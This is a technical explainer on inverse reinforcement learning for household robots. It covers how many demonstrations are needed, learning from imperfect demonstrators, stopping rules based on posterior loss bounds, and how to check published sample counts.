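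The learner can't recover the size of the rewards from a person with vanishing regret. The proof uses someone who takes the same one of four actions at every step. This person has no regret if that action has reward 1 and the others have reward 0, and also none if all four have reward 0.25. The two possible rewards for the repeated action differ by 0.75, so at every step the learner's estimate must be off by at least 0.375 in one of the two cases. This happens because the person never shows how they value the alternatives, not because they are still learning, and the same problem arises with a person who never errs.

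A Boltzmann-rational person keeps trying the alternatives, so their values can be recovered. The learner counts how often the person has taken each action, takes the logarithm of each share, divides by β, and shifts the results so that they add up to a fixed number. With probability at least 1 − δ, every value at step t is within

(2/(βκ)) × √(2 ln(2A(T − 1)/δ)/(t − 1)) + f(t − 1)/(κ(t − 1))

of the truth, where κ is the smaller of the rarest action's recorded share and its long-run probability. The first term comes from random choices and the second from the person's own wrong estimates. For two options with a gap of 1, β = 2 and f(t) = √t, the formula requires about 330,000 choices to bring both values within 0.1. For someone who has finished learning, the large-n approximation gives about 230.

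Most of that difference comes from loose constants. After 400 choices, the person's own estimates have been off by at most 0.05 on average, so their learning phase distorts the overall shares only slightly. Ignoring early choices isn't guaranteed to help, because the assumption limits the total of the person's errors but not when they occur.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues list as an open problem whether a learner can match this person's best action or predict their long-run behaviour. Their bound on the values already implies a weaker form of both, since choosing by estimates that are off by at most e loses at most 2e. A bound that doesn't get worse as the rarest action gets rarer remains an open problem.

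Hong and colleagues modeled a demonstrator who was still learning by stopping a simulated Lunar Lander pilot's training early. When the pilot had less training, the error in the inferred landing position grew, but again gradually.

### Several imperfect demonstrators

If three people live in the flat and none of them is an ideal guide, the learner can still combine what they show. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* does this without assuming how each person errs. Someone declares a level for each demonstrator, which is the most reward per step that the demonstrator could be losing compared with the best policy. A candidate reward survives if every demonstrator's loss under it stays within the declared level:

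(best possible reward per step) − (demonstrator's reward per step) ≤ declared level

Each new demonstrator adds one more condition, so the feasible set can only shrink or stay the same. The paper gives a simple case in which it must shrink. Let Z be the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators have visited, and α the share of time that the new demonstrator spends outside them. The set gets smaller if

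new demonstrator's declared level < α/Z

This is because all earlier demonstrators are optimal under the reward that pays 1/Z for every visited pair and nothing elsewhere, so their demonstrations have not ruled it out. The newcomer loses α/Z per step under this reward, and a declared level below that rules it out. If earlier residents have visited 40 of the flat's 80 pairs (Z = 40) and the newcomer spends 20% of the time elsewhere (α = 0.2), the level must be below 0.2/40 = 0.005, which is 40% of the average reward under the paper's normalisation. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a demonstrator with a higher level may also help.

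A new demonstrator who repeats what others have done helps only if their skill level rules out rewards that the earlier demonstrators' levels allowed, but one who visits new states can help even if they are no more skilled than the rest.

The paper also bounds how badly the optimal policy can do under any surviving reward. One bound is small if some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally. Another needs no near-optimal demonstrator, but every misleading reward must violate some demonstrator's condition. This works only if the declared levels are nearly exact. Setting a level too high lets misleading rewards survive, and setting it too low can exclude the true reward. Someone who has no idea of the levels has to tune them, starting with generous values and tightening them.

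The theorems assume exact knowledge of how often each person visits each state, so they don't give a number of episodes. In the experiment, each demonstrator provided 100 walks of 40 steps on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, some of them useful shortcuts. The table shows the loss of the optimal policy under the recovered reward, averaged over 20 maps. The comparison method fits a single reward to everyone's walks by maximum entropy, which uses the same kind of noisy model as Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's.

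| Demonstrators | Feasible set, 1 demonstrator | Feasible set, 20 demonstrators | Maximum entropy, 1 | Maximum entropy, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each knows one more portal than the last | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each knows a single, different portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

In the second row, 1,900 additional walks hardly helped the maximum-entropy learner. For each portal, 19 of the 20 demonstrators walked past it because they didn't know about it, and the learner mistook this for a preference. The feasible-set method reduced the loss by almost 90% using the same walks.

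The paper repeats the second test with a small language model and five demonstrators, each of whom could use one of five arithmetic tools. The learned reward scored a correct answer above a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. Maximum entropy averaged 32%, less than the 50% expected from a reward that doesn't distinguish between answers.

### Learn from examples of human error

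Armstrong and Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone generally can't reveal both what a person wants and how they err. Schwarzer and colleagues avoid this problem by collecting behaviour in tasks with known rewards and training a neural network to map the behaviour directly to the reward. The network needs no description of how people err, as long as new demonstrations come from the same kind of people as the training demonstrations.

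They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to reach a hidden goal, using several kinds of flawed demonstration. In one, the arm moved towards the goal, but at each step it had a set probability of heading for a random place instead. In another, it always moved to a place offset from the goal by a fixed rule. In the hardest, it circled the mirror image of the goal.

Random error limited what the network could learn, but consistent error hardly did. If a demonstrator always goes to the mirror image of the goal, anyone who knows that rule can work out exactly where the goal is, and the network learned the rule from its training data. The network therefore received one demonstration per task for the fixed offset, ten for the circles and, by default, 100 for the random errors.

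The network still performed well with a single demonstration in which 87% of the moves were random, and better with more demonstrations. At that rate, a recording of 150 steps contains about 20 that head for the goal.

The results for the circling demonstrations show the drawback of the training data. The score is averaged over the run, with 1 for being at the goal and 0 for being at the starting distance from it. A robot trained with the true reward scored 0.96.

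| Training tasks | 100 labelled states per task | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| 320 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| 1,280 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.93 |

Three standard methods that assume competent demonstrators all scored below zero, which means the arm ended up further from the goal, on average, than it started. In a harder task, the arm had to pick up an object and put it down at a destination, and the network received only gestures towards that destination. It scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 with the true reward.

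An installer who claims that one demonstration is enough should therefore also mention the training data. The full set contained 1,280 tasks with 100 demonstrations each, and all the rewards came from a simulator. To collect similar data for real households, someone would have to ask many people to carry out assigned tasks, and they may make different mistakes from people making their own breakfast.

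*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (Sagheb and Losey, 2025) takes the opposite approach and smooths the errors away. Its method learns a policy instead of a reward, so it serves only as a comparison. The method assumes that the person may have meant any action within a set distance of the recorded one, and searches for the most consistent policy within those limits. A distance of zero gives ordinary imitation, but too large a distance smooths out details of the task and can do worse than that.

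Twenty people used a joystick to play air hockey with a robot arm for two minutes each, and sometimes missed the puck. Sagheb and Losey trained the robot on between 200 and 3,200 state-action pairs from the pooled recordings, or 10 to 160 seconds of play, and repeated this ten times for each amount. Averaged over all amounts, the robot hit the puck significantly more often with their method, which uses smoothing, than with three other imitation methods. In preliminary tests, 100 pairs had been too few for any method. In simulations with artificial noise, all methods did about equally well when the demonstrations were perfect, and smoothing generally helped more as the noise increased.

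These counts are much smaller than those for measuring a preference, because the robot only has to work out what the players were trying to do. Smoothing is safe here because everyone had the same goal. But if some residents carry the cup to the kitchen and others to the study, the method will probably settle on one room for everyone. If a single resident goes to the kitchen 73% of the time, the method will tend to treat the other 27% of walks as mistakes, although they are the learner's only evidence of how much the kitchen is worth.

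## Decide when to stop and check a claimed number

A formula that requires 660,000 walks doesn't help an installer decide whether to watch for another week. The alternative is a stopping rule, a test that the learner runs on the recorded walks after each episode until the result is good enough. A learner with the wrong reward can pass many of these tests.

### Stop when the estimate stops changing

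Arora and colleagues end their sessions when the log-likelihood of the walks changes by no more than a small ε from one session to the next. If the log-likelihood is a total, the learner may never stop, because each new walk by an imperfect person lowers the total, typically by several units. If it is an average per walk, the learner can stop without having learned anything. A learner that keeps all its weights at zero gives every ten-step walk the same probability, so its average never changes and it stops at the second walk. With any other fixed weights, one more walk changes an average over n walks by an amount that shrinks as 1/n, so the learner still stops eventually.

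Even real convergence doesn't show that a learner has recovered the human's reward. In the cup and kitchen example, weights of (0.5, 0.3) and (0.8, 0) have the same likelihood, so a learner can settle on either.

Arora and colleagues also propose a stopping rule based on the value lost by using the learned policy. It requires the person's true policy, so they recommend it mainly for testing new methods. As printed, the rule ends learning when the loss falls by ε or less, and also when it rises. Their patrol experiments tested neither rule, because learning ended when the trajectories ran out.

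Trinh, Chen and Brown (2024), in *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, tried two other simple rules. Under the first, the robot stops when its policy has stayed the same for a set number of demonstrations. This can happen because the demonstrations are repetitive, such as when someone walks from the bedroom to the kitchen five evenings in a row. Under the second, the robot sets aside some demonstrations and stops when its policy matches all of them. A person who picks the better room 73% of the time would match a perfect policy on all ten of ten such choices only 4% of the time.

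### Stop when the confidence interval is narrow

A confidence interval for the reward itself needs a normalisation, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, show that an interval for the difference in total reward between two policies doesn't. Potential shaping adds the same amount to every policy's total from a given start, so it cancels out of the difference. They use the logarithm of the person's action probabilities as a substitute reward and derive confidence intervals for the difference that are valid in large samples. An installer could use such an interval to compare taking the cup to the kitchen or to the study in the same flat.

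The intervals assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational, that the learner knows the discount factor, and that every action has some minimum probability. Van der Laan and colleagues allow flexible rewards because an overly simple reward model can bias the estimates and make the intervals invalid. This can happen, for example, if the model has six weights but the person cares about a seventh feature.

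Repeated checking can also invalidate an interval. If the learner checks after each of ten equal batches and stops when the 95% interval for a preference excludes zero, it will find a preference 19% of the time even when the person has none. Stopping when the interval reaches a set width does less harm in large samples, where the width depends mainly on the number of walks. In small samples it can fail badly. If the person goes to the kitchen on the first five walks, the usual formula for a proportion gives 100% with an interval of zero width.

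Villin and colleagues prove a confidence region for the weights that holds simultaneously at every round after a warm-up, so the learner can check any number of times once the warm-up ends. The length of the warm-up depends on the true weights. For the flat with β = 1, one walk per round and a smallest curvature of 1 per walk, the formula gives a warm-up of about 600 million walks.

### Bound the policy's loss from posterior samples

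A robot can act well long before it knows the reward weights, so a more useful stopping rule is based on an upper bound on its policy's loss. Brown and Niekum compute such a bound with Bayesian IRL. The loss under a candidate reward is the highest total reward any policy could earn minus the total the robot's policy would earn.

Their limit is based on value at risk, a measure from finance. The 95% value at risk is the smallest number that the loss stays at or below with probability at least 95%. The calculation has four steps:

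1. Draw N rewards from the posterior. Brown and Niekum use Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes a change to the weights and accepts or rejects it according to how well the new weights explain the person's actions.
2. For each sampled reward, compute the loss of the robot's policy.
3. Sort the losses from smallest to largest.
4. Take the loss at position k = Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½, rounded up. Here α is the level of the value at risk, and z = 1.645 for 95% confidence.

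With N = 1,000 and α = 0.95, k is 961, which is 11 positions above the simple estimate, the 950th loss. The extra positions allow for a sample that happens to contain too few bad rewards. More samples make this allowance smaller relative to N, but only more demonstrations reduce the uncertainty about the reward. With fewer than 59 independent samples, even the largest loss isn't a limit with 95% confidence. Successive samples from a Markov chain resemble each other, so the learner needs more of them.

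In Brown and Niekum's grids, where the demonstrations were error-free, the average limit fell from 0.94 after one demonstration to 0.25 after five and 0.13 after nine.

The earlier example shows how the stopping rule works. A person prefers either the kitchen or the study by 0.5, with equal prior probability, and β = 2. Each walk multiplies the odds that the person prefers the chosen room by 2.7. When one room leads by three walks, the posterior probability that the person prefers it is 95.3%, and the 95% value at risk of going there drops from 0.5 to zero. Reaching this lead takes about six walks on average, compared with the 11 needed for equal reliability when the number of walks is fixed in advance. Checking after every walk does no harm here if the prior and the model of the person are right.

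In this example, the value at risk is zero despite a 4.7% chance of losing 0.5, and it would still be zero if the possible loss were 500. For dangerous tasks, a better measure is the conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst 5% of cases, which is 0.47 here. Bajgar and colleagues suggest it as a possible criterion for choosing the robot's policy.

The limit is also useful when the learner has too little data to stop. Brown and Niekum gave their method one 100-step demonstration of safe driving and three policies to rank. It correctly ranked a safe policy first, a careless one second and one that tried to hit other cars last, with limits of 0.85, 1.09 and 2.44. A worst-case limit based only on average features ranked the safe policy last, because the demonstration changed lanes at random while the safe policy preferred the right-hand lane. In another example, they adjusted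 a policy to lower its value at risk, and it learned to avoid a type of terrain that might have a very low reward. An uncertain robot can therefore act more cautiously as well as ask for more demonstrations.

### Test whether the demonstrations are sufficient

Because a loss depends on the scale of the rewards, Trinh and colleagues divide it by the loss of a policy that acts at random:

normalised loss = (best total − robot's total) / (best total − random policy's total)

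If the best policy earns 6, a random one earns 2 and the robot earns 5.2, the normalised loss is 0.8/4 = 0.2. A loss of 0 means the robot's policy is optimal, and 1 means it is no better than random. After each demonstration, the robot uses posterior samples to compute the value at risk of this loss, and stops if it is at or below a threshold chosen by the user.

In a test on 5 × 5 grids with four features, the limit came close to zero within five or six demonstrations. But each demonstration was a single error-free action in a randomly chosen state, so the robot had seen at most six of the 25 states and no complete episode. Other tests needed more data. When the rule required a minimum improvement over an existing policy, the robot saw about 67% of the states before stopping, and Trinh and colleagues report similar numbers for normalised loss.

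They tested thresholds from 0.1 to 0.5 in a gridworld, a driving simulator and two environments with continuous states. In the first two, the robot's decisions to stop were almost always right, and it needed at least 25% fewer demonstrations than with the rule that sets some demonstrations aside. The unchanged-policy rule needed even fewer in these environments, with a median difference of 12%, but it was much less accurate. On a set of gridworlds, Abbeel and Ng's bound requires 1.6 million demonstrations for a threshold of 0.1 and 65,000 for a threshold of 0.5.

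The version based on improvement is flawed because it divides the improvement by the existing policy's total reward, which can be negative. If the robot raises that total from −2 to −1, the formula gives −50%. An installer should use this version only when the existing policy's total is clearly positive.

Trinh and colleagues also ran a study with 11 people, who taught a simulated robot through an online interface. In the gridworld they received a reward function, and in the driving task they designed their own. The threshold was a normalised loss of 0.3.

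| Rule | Share of states shown, gridworld | Share of states shown, driving | Rating out of 5, gridworld | Rating out of 5, driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on normalised loss | 22% | 25% | 4.31 | 4.15 |
| Unchanged policy | 45% | 69% | 3.47 | 3.00 |
| Match with demonstrations set aside | 64% | 60% | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The reductions in demonstrations were statistically significant, but the differences in ratings were not. People needed over 60% fewer demonstrations than the simulated demonstrator, probably because they chose informative situations instead of random ones. Someone going about their day in the flat isn't trying to teach, so an installer shouldn't count on this reduction.

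### What the bound is worth if the model of the person is wrong

The 95% in these limits is a probability under the learner's own model. In the kitchen-and-study example, suppose the learner assumes β = 2 but the true value is 0.5. It still stops at a lead of three walks and reports 95.3% confidence, but it is right only 68% of the time.

Brown and Niekum tested this kind of error with a demonstrator who acted at random on 20% of steps. When the learner assumed β = 50, its limits often fell below the true loss. Values above 1 and up to 10 gave reliable limits that were still tighter than the worst-case one. Earlier studies had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrations, so a setting copied from them could easily make the limit too optimistic. In tests by Trinh and colleagues, the robot wrongly decided to stop in fewer than 5% of cases as long as fewer than about 20% of demonstrations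 were suboptimal. Their human participants gave suboptimal demonstrations 14% of the time in the gridworld and 8% in the driving task.

A systematic bias is worse, because more data makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. The short-sighted person in the earlier example values the kitchen at 0.8, but the learner infers 0.49 and sends the robot to the living room. With enough walks, the computed limit shrinks to zero, while the true loss at γ = 0.9 is 0.81 × 0.8 − 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.2. Testing the model on new walks in the same flat won't reveal the error, because the wrong reward predicts the person's choices there perfectly.

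The prior can mislead too, especially after only a few demonstrations. Brown and Niekum, like Trinh and colleagues, use a uniform prior over weights and leave other priors to future work or the user. Lazzati and Metelli showed that a uniform prior isn't necessarily neutral.

An installer can guard against some of these errors by computing the limit for several plausible priors and values of β, and stopping only when every limit is below the threshold. A stronger check is to give people tasks with known rewards and compare the limit with the true loss. If the limit holds in all of 59 independent tasks, the installer can be 95% confident that it fails in fewer than 5% of similar tasks. People may behave differently in assigned tasks, so this doesn't guarantee that the limit holds for their ordinary routines.

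### Check a published number

The same caution applies to a number in a paper or a sales brochure. Seven checks cover the most common ways in which such a number can mislead:

1. Find out what counts as one demonstration. It may be a single action, as in the 5 × 5 grids. It may also exclude failed attempts. In *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026), a study of ordinary reinforcement learning, an operator in virtual reality needed 230 attempts and 35 minutes to produce ten accepted demonstrations of a complete task.
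2. Identify the target. A number for predicting the next room or matching the person's performance doesn't apply to the weights.
3. Look up the threshold and its scale. AceIRL's experiments divide regret by the gap between the best and worst policies, while Trinh and colleagues use the gap between the best policy and a random one. If the worst policy in the earlier example earns −1, the same loss of 0.8 is 0.11 on the first scale and 0.2 on the second.
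4. Ask who or what produced the demonstrations, and how. In *FOMI* (2026), an imitation-learning study, 25 demonstrations per task led to a 42.0% success rate when people recorded them without the robot and 70.5% when they operated the robot remotely. Remote operation took about twice as long per demonstration, but 50 recordings without the robot, which take about the same time as 25 with it, still gave only 59.1%.
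5. Count the random seeds, meaning the independent repetitions of the experiment. With three, one lucky run can change the conclusion.
6. List everything else the learner had, such as a map, a simulator, practice time or data from related tasks. Gui, Doshi and Banerjee (2026), in *ConTraIRL*, transfer rewards to new combinations of goals and environments without a full demonstration there. But the learner does get full demonstrations from related environments, a few of the demonstrator's states from the new one, and labels for the stages of the task.
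7. Look for a test in a changed environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that for a wide class of models of the person, a reward learned in one environment may lead to the wrong policy when the effects of actions change. Even a slightly different discount factor can be enough.

### BC-IRL and AIRL look alike until the test gets harder

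*BC-IRL* (Szot, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared two methods of learning a reward for a simulated robot arm that had to reach a target point. Adversarial IRL (AIRL) learns a reward that separates the demonstrator's states from the learner's. This tends to put high rewards along the demonstrated paths and low ones everywhere else. BC-IRL adjusts the reward until a policy trained on it chooses the demonstrated actions. The policy explores during training, so the reward also has to guide it when it is away from the demonstrated paths.

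During reward learning, the targets were in a cube with sides of 0.2 metres. For the tests, Szot and colleagues kept the learned reward fixed and trained a new policy on targets from a larger cube, with sides of 0.4 metres (medium) or 0.55 metres (hard). The table shows the share of successful attempts.

| Demonstrations | BC-IRL, training | AIRL, training | BC-IRL, medium | AIRL, medium | BC-IRL, hard | AIRL, hard |
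|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
| 25 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.38 |

In the hard test, neither method is reliable even with 100 demonstrations, and AIRL fails more often than it succeeds. Yet five demonstrations appear to be enough for either method if you look only at the training results. More demonstrations don't consistently help, so the choice of method and test matters more here than the number of demonstrations.

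The table is weaker evidence for BC-IRL than it appears, because each result comes from only three seeds. With 25 demonstrations, the difference of 0.08 in the hard test is smaller than its standard error of about 0.09. Only the difference at 100 demonstrations would pass a conventional significance test, and only narrowly. The paper lists AIRL's hard-test success with 100 demonstrations as 0.34 in the main results but 0.38 in the appendix. The abstract's claim of "over twice the success rate" is true only with the 0.34 figure, since BC-IRL's rate is exactly twice 0.38.

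The number of demonstrations also doesn't include the robot's practice. In a simpler navigation task, learning the reward took 5 million steps in the simulator, and training a new policy took another 5 million. After this training, AIRL's policy still ended far from the goal, at an average distance of 0.53, but with 15 million steps it came within 0.08. AIRL's reward was therefore less wrong than the first result suggested, but much harder to learn from.

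### A newer comparison

Villin and colleagues (2026) compared several methods over 20 seeds, using a simulated Boltzmann-rational demonstrator and small random environments. To test transfer, they trained each method on 100 trajectories from varied environments, then measured its largest loss across 1,000 new environments. Rewards transferred about equally poorly between any two training environments in the "evenly varied" set, while some pairs in the "unevenly varied" set were much more alike than others.

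| Method | Largest loss, evenly varied set | Largest loss, unevenly varied set |
|---|---|---|
| IRL, choosing the most informative environment | 0.029 | 0.126 |
| IRL, taking turns through the environments | 0.032 | 0.196 |
| IRL in one environment | 0.182 | 0.244 |
| Copying the demonstrator's actions from one environment | 0.151 | 0.200 |
| GAIL in one environment | 0.266 | 0.961 |

All five methods used 100 trajectories, but the largest loss in the second column is almost eight times the smallest. Learning a reward from a single environment did even worse than copying the actions, although people usually learn a reward so that it will transfer to new environments.

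Villin and colleagues also prove that the loss in a new environment has two parts. More demonstrations in the training environments reduce one part but not the other, which comes from aspects of the reward that none of those environments can reveal. If a robot keeps making the same mistakes in a rearranged flat, the installer should therefore record some walks there instead of collecting another 1,000 in the old layout.
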